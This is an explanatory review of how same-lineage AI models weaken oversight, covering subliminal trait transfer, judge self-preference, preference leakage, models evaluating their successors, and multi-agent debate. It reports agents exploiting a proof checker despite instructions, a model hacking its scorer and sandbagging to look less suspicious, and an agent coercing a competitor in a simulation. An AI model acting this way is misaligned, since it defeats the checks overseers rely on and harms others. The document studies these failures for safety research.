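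Many defences work only if developers already know what to look for. For example, developers can request the unwanted behaviour openly during training so that the student doesn't adopt it as its default, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that they must know the trait to do this. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far training could move a student towards a known trait, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from about 30% to 6%. General restraints are less dependable, and Feng and colleagues found that common ways of keeping a student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger.

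*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts and mixing data from several teachers can reduce transfer. Neither method requires knowing which trait might be passed on. Some traits can also be detected after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector that identified preferences for particular words almost perfectly in its tests, but finds that rules that apply only under certain conditions remain hard to audit.

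Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model becomes misaligned at any point in development, it could pass the misalignment on to later versions. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research group FAR.AI, who reviewed their paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that at the largest companies this is more likely to happen by accident than through misuse. The paper's experiments support part of the warning, since deliberately planted misalignment passed to a student with the same base model. It is still an inference that accidental misalignment would survive a company's full training process, with its many data sources and later corrections.

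## How models grade their own relatives

Developers often use a judge model from the same family to test whether a newly trained model is better than the last one. The new model may score highly because its answers are good, or because the judge favours them for some other reason. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

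Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own or its relatives' outputs higher than their quality warrants. A judge is right to rank its own answer first when that answer is the best, so measuring self-preference requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

### Judges that recognise their own summaries

An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which the model had written. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged the results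 over both orders.

The researchers could detect self-preference without asking people to rate the summaries. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7. If GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, it would prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3. For each pair of models, the two confidences added up to more than 1, so the models could not both have been applying the same fair standard, though the sum doesn't show which of them was biased.

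GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others' with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning (brief further training) on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This trend also held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. In one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tended to prefer whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even if the label was false.

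Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition causes preference. Training a model to pick its own summary when asked one question might also make it more likely to pick that summary when asked another.

### Separating favouritism from quality

The simplest measure compares the scores a judge gives its own outputs with the scores it gives other models' outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher on average than other models' outputs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But GPT-5.5 may just have written better texts than Grok. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in quality, although naming a text's author to the judge could still bias its score in either direction.

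Another approach is to use questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are better. But when its own answer is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to prefer it.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a strong model gives the worse of two answers to 50 of 1,000 questions and prefers its own answer in 60% of those cases. A weak model gives the worse answer to 300 and prefers its own in 40%. The strong model then wrongly prefers its own answer 30 times, and the weak one 120 times. The strong model is the fairer judge overall, but it is more likely to prefer its own answer when that answer is worse.

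Even those 30 choices may not show favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to grade other models' answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer by another model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. If the figures were 60% and 55%, self-preference would account for only five percentage points. The paper estimates that this correction could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. The correction lowers the measured bias without making the judge more reliable, and in this example the judge would still prefer its own inferior answer 60% of the time.

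A third method needs no answer key. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer:

answer rank bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If outside judges give an answer an average rank of 2.5 and the model that wrote it gives it 1.9, the bias is 0.6 places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out, and even a model that writes poor answers can show self-preference. The method assumes that the outside judges are a fair standard, which is doubtful if some of them are related to the model.

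*Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to families by never letting a judge score its own outputs, so any favouritism must be towards other models. It also cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference even when judges graded against a rubric. One possible cause is familiarity. The paper describes earlier research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Text from a related model may be less surprising to a judge than text from an unrelated one, and the judge may score it higher for that reason.

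### Judging a model trained on the judge's own answers

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. They did this with two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.
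3. Two of these students answered the same test questions, and the teachers judged which student's answers were better.

Let W be the share of comparisons a student wins when its own teacher is the judge, and V the share it wins when the other student's teacher is the judge. The student's advantage is

(W − V) / (W + V),

and the preference leakage score is the average of this advantage for the two students. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the score is 20%. GPT-4o ranks its own student first, and Gemini ranks its own student first, although both judges have read exactly the same answers.

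Whether the ranking reverses depends on how close the students are. Suppose each teacher adds ten percentage points to its own student's win rate.

| Student A's win rate with a neutral judge | With A's teacher | With B's teacher | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | Reverses |
| 55% | 65% | 45% | Reverses |
| 65% | 75% | 55% | A is first with both |

A large difference in quality still shows up despite this bias, but a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model could easily pick the worse one.

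With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps neither judge in the last pair favoured its own student, or perhaps both favoured the same features in both students' answers. Shared preferences would cancel out because the score measures only how far the two judges disagree.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that generated the training data. The last column of the table converts their scores into the win rate a student would get from the related judge if the two students were equally good.

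| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

In the second row, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The researchers did the same with Gemini. The bias was almost as strong after two rounds of training as after one. In the third row, GPT-4 Turbo judged GPT-4o's student and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged Gemini 1.5 Flash's. The fourth row used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

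Closer relatives showed more bias, but all these figures come from one pair of companies and one small student model. The older judges were also weaker. A judge that chooses more erratically produces win rates closer to 50%, so part of the drop in the last row may reflect the judges' lower ability rather than a more distant relationship.

Judges don't seem to need to recognize their own students' writing to favor it. When asked to identify it, they did no better than chance, with accuracies between 30% and 53%. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Much of this was style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

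Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It also depended on how the teacher trained the student. When the teacher only marked the better of two answers instead of writing them, the leakage score was 5.2%. A developer could therefore reduce this bias without changing the judge.

### A bias that can be corrected and a blind spot that can't

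A constant bias is fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it. If a judge model scores its relatives' answers 0.4 points higher than careful human graders do, whether the answers are good or bad, the developer can subtract 0.4 from those scores.

Li and colleagues tried something similar with comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer by one of its students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model's answer. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while rewriting the answers or changing the judge's prompt didn't help. Because some of the gap remained after the adjustment, the bias seems not to have been constant. Leakage also varies with the type of question, so a correction worked out on essays could be wrong for code.

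Subtracting a judge's average bias from its scores doesn't correct for a blind spot that the judge shares with the author. Suppose a model writes 1,000 research reports. Of these, 950 are sound and deserve a score of 8 out of 10. The other 50 use a faulty statistical method and deserve a 3, but the judge learned the same method and gives them an 8 too. The judge's scores are therefore too high by 0.25 points on average. If the developer subtracts 0.25 from every score, the faulty reports still get the same score as the sound ones, 7.75.

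Other judges that had learned the same method would give the 50 faulty reports the same high scores, so there would be no disagreement to measure. Likewise, the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't establish fairness, because two judges can agree when both are wrong.

To find the faulty reports, the developer needs something that doesn't share the blind spot, such as a rerun of the analysis or a statistician who knows the right method. The developer can also plant errors and count how many the judge catches. This measures the judge's miss rate, but only for the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

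### Models that work on their own evaluations

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that reports how they tested it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests in this way, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

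Anthropic thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular if it rests partly on evaluations that the model had helped to debug. The company was monitoring the problem but still developing mitigations, and in the meantime it relied partly on people. An internal stress-testing team criticised the report on the model's capabilities, outside experts gave advice, and the chief executive and a senior safety officer made the final decision on which safeguards the model required.

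The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in the review *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), responded that AI companies need independent evaluators with real authority. He also credited Anthropic for the disclosure and thought most companies would not publish as much. The most detailed examples all come from Anthropic, perhaps only because it discloses more than its competitors.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of self-preference in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models graded the safety of an AI agent's behaviour in simulated tasks. Anthropic told each judge either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told that the author was Claude. The stated author changed the scores given by Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and those given by an early version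 of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1.

This is good evidence that the label "Claude" has little effect on the newer judges. But a small model wrote all the transcripts so that judges could not recognise their own work. The test therefore can't detect a preference for a relative's style, which is how preference leakage seems to work, or a blind spot that judge and author share.

The gap matters because Anthropic cites an earlier version of this test to defend another evaluation. In that evaluation, Opus 4.6 graded about 1,000 conversations for how well Mythos Preview followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic warned that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for that reason alone. It didn't consider the grader's biases a large factor, citing the self-preference test for Opus 4.6, but that test measures favouritism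 and so offers only weak reassurance about shared reasoning.

The same card shows that a judge can catch serious misconduct by a member of its own family. It describes a search for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher checked the 20 transcripts or excerpts that it flagged. In two, Mythos Preview had hacked the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In another, Mythos Preview had several ways to cheat and chose one with a worse score to look less suspicious.

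Checking the flagged transcripts shows how many alarms were false, but not how many problems the judge missed. If a person also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no problems, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all unflagged transcripts contained a problem that this reader would notice.

By the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026, Claude models had taken on more of the assessment:

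- Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and rated how concerning they were. Researchers reviewed these summaries and related transcripts. They found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.
- Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 each put the new model through about 1,300 difficult scenarios. Anthropic reports that the two generally agreed, and that no significant difference between models would have reversed if it had used only the other investigator. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one investigator distorted the results, but both were Claude models, so it says little about faults they share.
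- Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the section on alignment and compared it with the company's internal discussions. It judged the draft broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

For the last review, Mythos Preview was told to avoid earlier reviews, because without that instruction it found the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and produced something very similar. The instruction made the last review less dependent on the earlier one, although the same model wrote both.

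Judge models now also help to interpret what happens inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how a judge scored readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that the model had treated a safety test as a test and changed what it did. The judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An error by the judge could also change the percentage.

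Outside testing is the safeguard that depends least on Claude's own judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of Claude Fable 5.1. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's system cards, but it doesn't test the models.

Outside testers have also found behavior that a developer's own tests were less likely to reveal. Before the release of Mythos Preview, Andon Labs had an early version run a simulated vending-machine business against other Claude models. The new model made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic called this a valuable source of evidence because its own testing of long competitions between agents was still limited.

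## Copies of one model compared with mixed teams

A judge model usually evaluates work only after it is finished, but agents on a shared project can read and object to one another's results along the way. If copies of one model could reliably correct one another like this, a laboratory would have less need for a second model family.

### A hundred copies and one flawed checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. As Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, the agents had to prove 71 formal conjectures, which are mathematical statements written so that software can check a proof. Some were simple and others were unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. The system added every proof that the automatic checker accepted to this library. The agents were told not to try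 to bypass the checker.

In just under an hour, the agents correctly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the checker. Others found its false proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems all had false solutions. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
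| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 cheated, so identical weights did not produce identical behaviour. The agents had different personas and saw different things at different times. One began cheating after it saw false proofs pass and decided that the threat of rejection was a bluff. Each problem also closed as soon as one agent had an accepted solution, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. The agents that didn't know about the flaw never had to choose whether to exploit it, so their conduct is not evidence of honesty.

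The copies caught one another cheating but couldn't stop it. Whistleblowers warned their peers, filed bug reports and staged boycotts. They had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody read the feedback channel during the run.

The library spread the false proofs, but it also let the whistleblowers inspect them. In The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, this is the main reason to doubt that less communication would have helped. Sparse networks like Zollman's might have slowed the cheating, but they would also have hidden the evidence. It would probably be better to let any agent suspend a disputed proof until a person or a second checker has examined it.

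The study doesn't establish that the agents' shared lineage caused the cheating to spread. Only one agent had to find the flaw, and a checker that accepts a false proof from Gemini would accept the same proof from Claude. A mixed team might have contained fewer agents willing to copy the method, or it might have found the flaw sooner because its members tried more things. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but repeating the same set-up can't separate the effect of lineage from the effects of the library, the checker and the rule that closed each problem. To do that, researchers would have to change only the mix of models and run each version several times.

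### Copies that make the same choices

Copies can also behave much more uniformly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

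Uniform behaviour can cause problems when agents share a resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also tested whether a group would listen to a member who knew something the others didn't. Four copies of a model had to make a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members held other facts that should have been enough to show which option was right. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. A single agent that knew all the facts was right nearly every time.

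Each model could judge the evidence well alone, so the groups failed at sharing or using it. Dietrich and List's jurors were limited to one body of evidence, whereas these agents had more but mostly didn't use it. Human groups often make this mistake too, so it isn't unique to copies of one model. Mythos 5's large lead also suggests that a better model can overcome much of the problem without models from another family.

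### Different starting points for one model

A laboratory can try to spread copies out by telling them where to begin. In Anthropic's trial on supervising stronger models, the nine Claude agents had each received a different research direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared them with nine agents that received none. A Claude model sorted the agents' ideas into eleven categories, such as filtering the data or combining several models. The researchers then measured how spread out the agents were by the Shannon entropy,

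H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in category i. If all nine agents work in one category, H is 0, and if they work in nine different categories, it is about 3.2.

Without assigned starting directions, the copies soon crowded into a few categories, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Copies given directions stayed spread out, improved faster and reached a higher final score. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind on one dataset, so luck could explain part of the difference in scores.

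Vague directions worked best. In earlier development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the results were much worse. The ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded good failed in practice. Copies could explore different areas when given different directions, but the ideas Claude generated on its own stayed concentrated in a few areas.

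A follow-up found much less benefit from variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train known faults out of small models. One fault was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a true answer to agree with the user. The agents converged strongly, and 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Their scores still kept rising, and across ten faults, how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

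Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas by experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups had similar results. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't improve the results.

The tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. The faults studied in the follow-up already had a large literature, and every agent received the same survey of it before starting. The agents may have converged on a method because it was known to work, and on two faults they switched methods when another scored better. The human ideas were also specific, and specific guidance did badly in the earlier trial. Assigned directions are probably most useful when nobody yet knows a good method.

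A single model could also go beyond its usual ideas when the researchers required it to. They ran two more agents whose proposals had to be rated novel enough by a judge model. Their methods scored as well as the usual ones or better. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, however, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

Sharing results seems to have helped these teams. When the researchers removed the shared forum, the agents working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%, although this compares only one run with the forum and one without. The forum let agents build on one another's code, much as DeepMind's library did before the flaw was discovered.

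Different ways of organising copies can also lead them to different discoveries. Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with copies that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the cooperating agents processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws they found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computing. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. Anthropic considers the methods largely complementary, although those 12 were more than half of what the separate agents found.

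### Debate between copies

In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and may change its own answer. After a few rounds, the copies vote. Debate could correct errors that voting alone can't, because a good argument from one copy might lead a mistaken majority to change their answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They had five copies of a model answer seven sets of questions using several forms of debate, and compared the results with a vote on the copies' first answers.

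| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On average across all seven sets, debate beat a single copy, but a simple vote did even better. Debate also had no advantage in a test of the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the sets.

To explain this, Choi and colleagues modelled each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average, three of the five are right, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance of a correct answer is still 60%. A particular first round can raise or lower that chance, but the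 average stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

Taking a majority vote of the five copies' first answers raises accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. After one round of debate in this model, a new vote is right only 67.5% of the time, because the same chance successes or errors in the first answers have influenced all five copies.

The theorem assumes that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, and that agents only count answers, so a sound argument sways them no more than a bad one. Debate can be expected to reveal the truth only if the second assumption is false. Choi and colleagues tested it indirectly and found that the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that good arguments had little extra influence on these models. More capable models may be better at recognising good arguments.

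Debate did much better when the researchers prevented agents from abandoning a right answer. In five-round debates, this raised Qwen's average from 71% to 83%, well above the result for voting. The method required an answer key, but in some research a proof checker or a set of software tests could replace the key. The researchers also tried a version that needs no key, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority. In two-round debates, this version raised the average from about 73% to 76%, roughly level with voting.

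Later work suggests that much of the gain from debate comes from trying again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of up to 30 copies. Some agents read their peers' answers, while others saw only their own earlier answer and reconsidered it. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 10% accuracy on a set of hard arithmetic problems. Debate added 16.4 percentage points, and reconsidering alone added 18.2. The variety of answers changed similarly whether agents reconsidered their own answers or read irrelevant answers to other questions.

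Debate made the copies' answers more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated an effective team size from the variety of the agents' answers. On the arithmetic problems, 30 copies that reconsidered alone counted as about six, and 30 that debated counted as about 1.8. A team whose members all gave the right answer would count as one, so this size doesn't measure how many agents reasoned independently. But these teams got most of the arithmetic problems wrong, so a size of 1.8 means that the debating copies often agreed on a mistake.

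Teams that combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models stayed more varied than teams of Qwen models alone. As teams grew, the effective size of debating Qwen teams levelled off at about 1.2 or 1.8, depending on the test, and that of mixed teams at between 1.8 and 2.9. The mixed teams' effective size was clearly higher but still small for a team of 30, and more varied answers are not necessarily better.

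### Adding weaker models to a strong one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) supports the case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a request, and models in the next layer read all those answers before writing their own. On a test of how well models follow instructions, a mixture of freely available models scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

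Comparing a mixed team with a single answer from one model can't show whether a gain came from having different models or just from having many answers to combine. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by taking six answers from the strongest model instead of one from each of six models. The same separate model combined the answers in both cases. The single model's answers scored 65.7% when combined, compared with 59.1% for the mixture.

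The six models had been far from equal. Alone, the strongest scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%. Li and colleagues then varied the models and their randomness in about 70 teams and fitted the results to

team performance = α × quality + β × diversity + γ,

with quality and diversity on comparable scales. Quality is the members' average accuracy, and diversity measures how much their answers differ. On three sets of questions, α was 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7, while β was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Both helped, but quality helped more. The mixtures had bought their diversity at too high a price in quality.

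Mixing models came closest to being worthwhile when each model was good at something different. On a combined test of general knowledge, code and mathematics, the best mixture scored 60.0%, while six answers from the model with the best average scored 59.7%. Using only the best model for each subject, known in advance, raised the score to 62.7%. A mixture is therefore more useful when nobody knows beforehand which model suits the problem.

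Even when two models were equally accurate, mixing them didn't guarantee a better result than using copies of one. A Llama and a Qwen model each scored about 66% alone on the general knowledge questions. Combining six Qwen answers gave 69.0%, combining six Llama answers gave 71.3%, and combining three from each gave 70.7%.

### Keeping the differences in a mixed team

Mixed teams can also lose their advantage by communicating too much. In *The Interaction Tax*, the team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini that avoided zero scores on the optimisation problems began with different kinds of solutions. These solutions became much more alike within one round once the agents read one another's complete work. In three forms of teamwork that involved such reading, discussion slightly improved the results of teams of copies but worsened those of mixed teams. This is partly because a mixed team's independent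 solutions are more varied to begin with, so it has more to lose. Mixed teams kept a small gain when the agents worked separately and another agent then combined their solutions.

Criticism was more useful when faults were easier to find. In one problem, agents had to pack items without exceeding a weight limit, so they could check a packing by adding up the weights and fix it by removing something. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid packing in all ten runs, while teams of copies did so in two. Another problem asked for a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, where finding a forbidden trio means searching many combinations. Mixed teams failed in all ten runs, while copies succeeded in six. These results come from only two problems, with ten runs of each kind, so they only suggest that a checker from another model family adds most when it can point to a specific error.

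The benefit of diversity measured in that study also came from only three problems. It nearly disappeared when the researchers left out one of them, on which GPT-4o gave the same high-scoring answer every time.

Mixed teams may also find it harder to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams in a game with a warrior, a forager and a miner. The mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the average for the same models in teams of copies. They mostly scored higher on the game's basic tasks, and five of the six had overall scores within 0.8 points of the average for teams of copies. A laboratory could avoid some of this difficulty by using another model family only to check finished work, which requires little coordination.

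### When difference makes up for lower accuracy

Whether a different checker is better than a copy depends on its error rate and its error correlation with the researcher. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no questions, and a person investigates whenever they disagree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation is ρ, they are both wrong on a fraction

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

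of questions, and nobody investigates those. The table assumes that the researcher is wrong on 10%.

| Checker | Checker's error rate | ρ | Errors nobody notices | Right answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Different model | 10% | 0.4 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Different model | 20% | 0.4 | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Different model | 30% | 0.4 | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Different model | 30% | 0.2 | 5.7% | 24.3% |

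The correlations of 0.8 for copies and 0.4 for different models are close to the averages in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. At those values, a different model that is wrong twice as often as a copy still leaves fewer unnoticed errors, but one that is wrong three times as often does not. A less accurate checker also raises more false alarms, shown in the last column, and somebody must investigate them all. A laboratory can do that more easily for a few crucial safety results than for every line of code.

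For numerical estimates, the condition is stricter. Let the strong model's typical error be 1 and the weaker model's be k, let ρ be the correlation between their errors, and let r be the correlation between two copies of the strong model. The average of the two different models has a variance of (1 + k² + 2ρk)/4, and the average of two copies has a variance of (1 + r)/2. Mixing therefore helps if

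k² + 2ρk < 1 + 2r.

Suppose the errors of two copies of a strong model have a correlation r of 0.8, and the strong model's errors have a correlation ρ of 0.4 with a weaker model's. An equal-weight average of the two models is then at least as accurate as an average of the two copies if the weaker model's typical error is no more than about 26% larger than the strong model's. If ρ is 0.7, the limit is only about 6%. Giving the strong model more weight would raise these limits.

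*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) proves that, among teams of three models answering multiple-choice questions, a team with lower average accuracy can still win if its members share sufficiently fewer errors and their wrong answers are sufficiently spread out. In the paper's test with 11 models of similar size, random teams averaged 71.9% across seven sets of questions, teams chosen only for accuracy averaged 74.7%, and teams chosen for both accuracy and difference averaged 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing accurate members, and choosing for difference as well added 0.8 points.

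### Panels of judges

A panel that gives every judge one vote can be less accurate than its best judge. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time and two weaker judges are each right 70% of the time. Even if their errors are completely independent, the majority is right only 89% of the time, because the weaker judges are sometimes both wrong and outvote the strong one. The weaker judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also failed to improve their panel's vote.

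Agreement among related judges is also weak evidence. Suppose half of all results are sound, and a judge approves 90% of sound results and 20% of faulty ones. After one approval, the chance that a result is sound is 82%. A second approval raises that chance by less when the two judges' decisions are more strongly correlated on results of the same quality.

| Second judge | Correlation | Chance that a result both approve is sound |
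|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 84% |
| Different model | 0.4 | 89% |
| Independent judge | 0 | 95% |

A copy's approval adds only two percentage points, although the panel's vote is unanimous. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. Judges also agree when a result is plainly right, so a developer can't tell from the votes alone why they agreed. Gradient Institute suggests adding people, rule-based checks and differently trained judge models to the panel.

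## The argument that a single lineage weakens oversight

A company that assesses a new model has to weigh many experiments, audits and reviews together. Their agreement may mean little if relatives of the new model produced most of them. The argument that this weakens oversight has four premises:

1. A checker catches an error only so far as it doesn't share that error.
2. Related models share more errors than unrelated ones.
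3. A family that trains and grades its own members adds to the errors they share.
4. No outside check makes up for the loss.

If all four are true, a laboratory with one lineage misses errors that less closely related checkers would catch with the same amount of checking. The laboratory might still make fewer errors in total if its one model family is excellent and the alternative is a mixture of mediocre ones.

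### How honest research could mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader argument that includes lineage. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents, together with people, to work out how to make the next generation safe. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys that agent, which then helps assess its successor.

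Bowkis and colleagues consider how this plan could fail if agents that aren't scheming produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, but they set those possibilities aside.

Such errors are easiest to find in crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, where there are clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably agree on whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Safety research has many of these, because a company can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead measure substitutes,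 such as honesty tests, and must judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour they care about.

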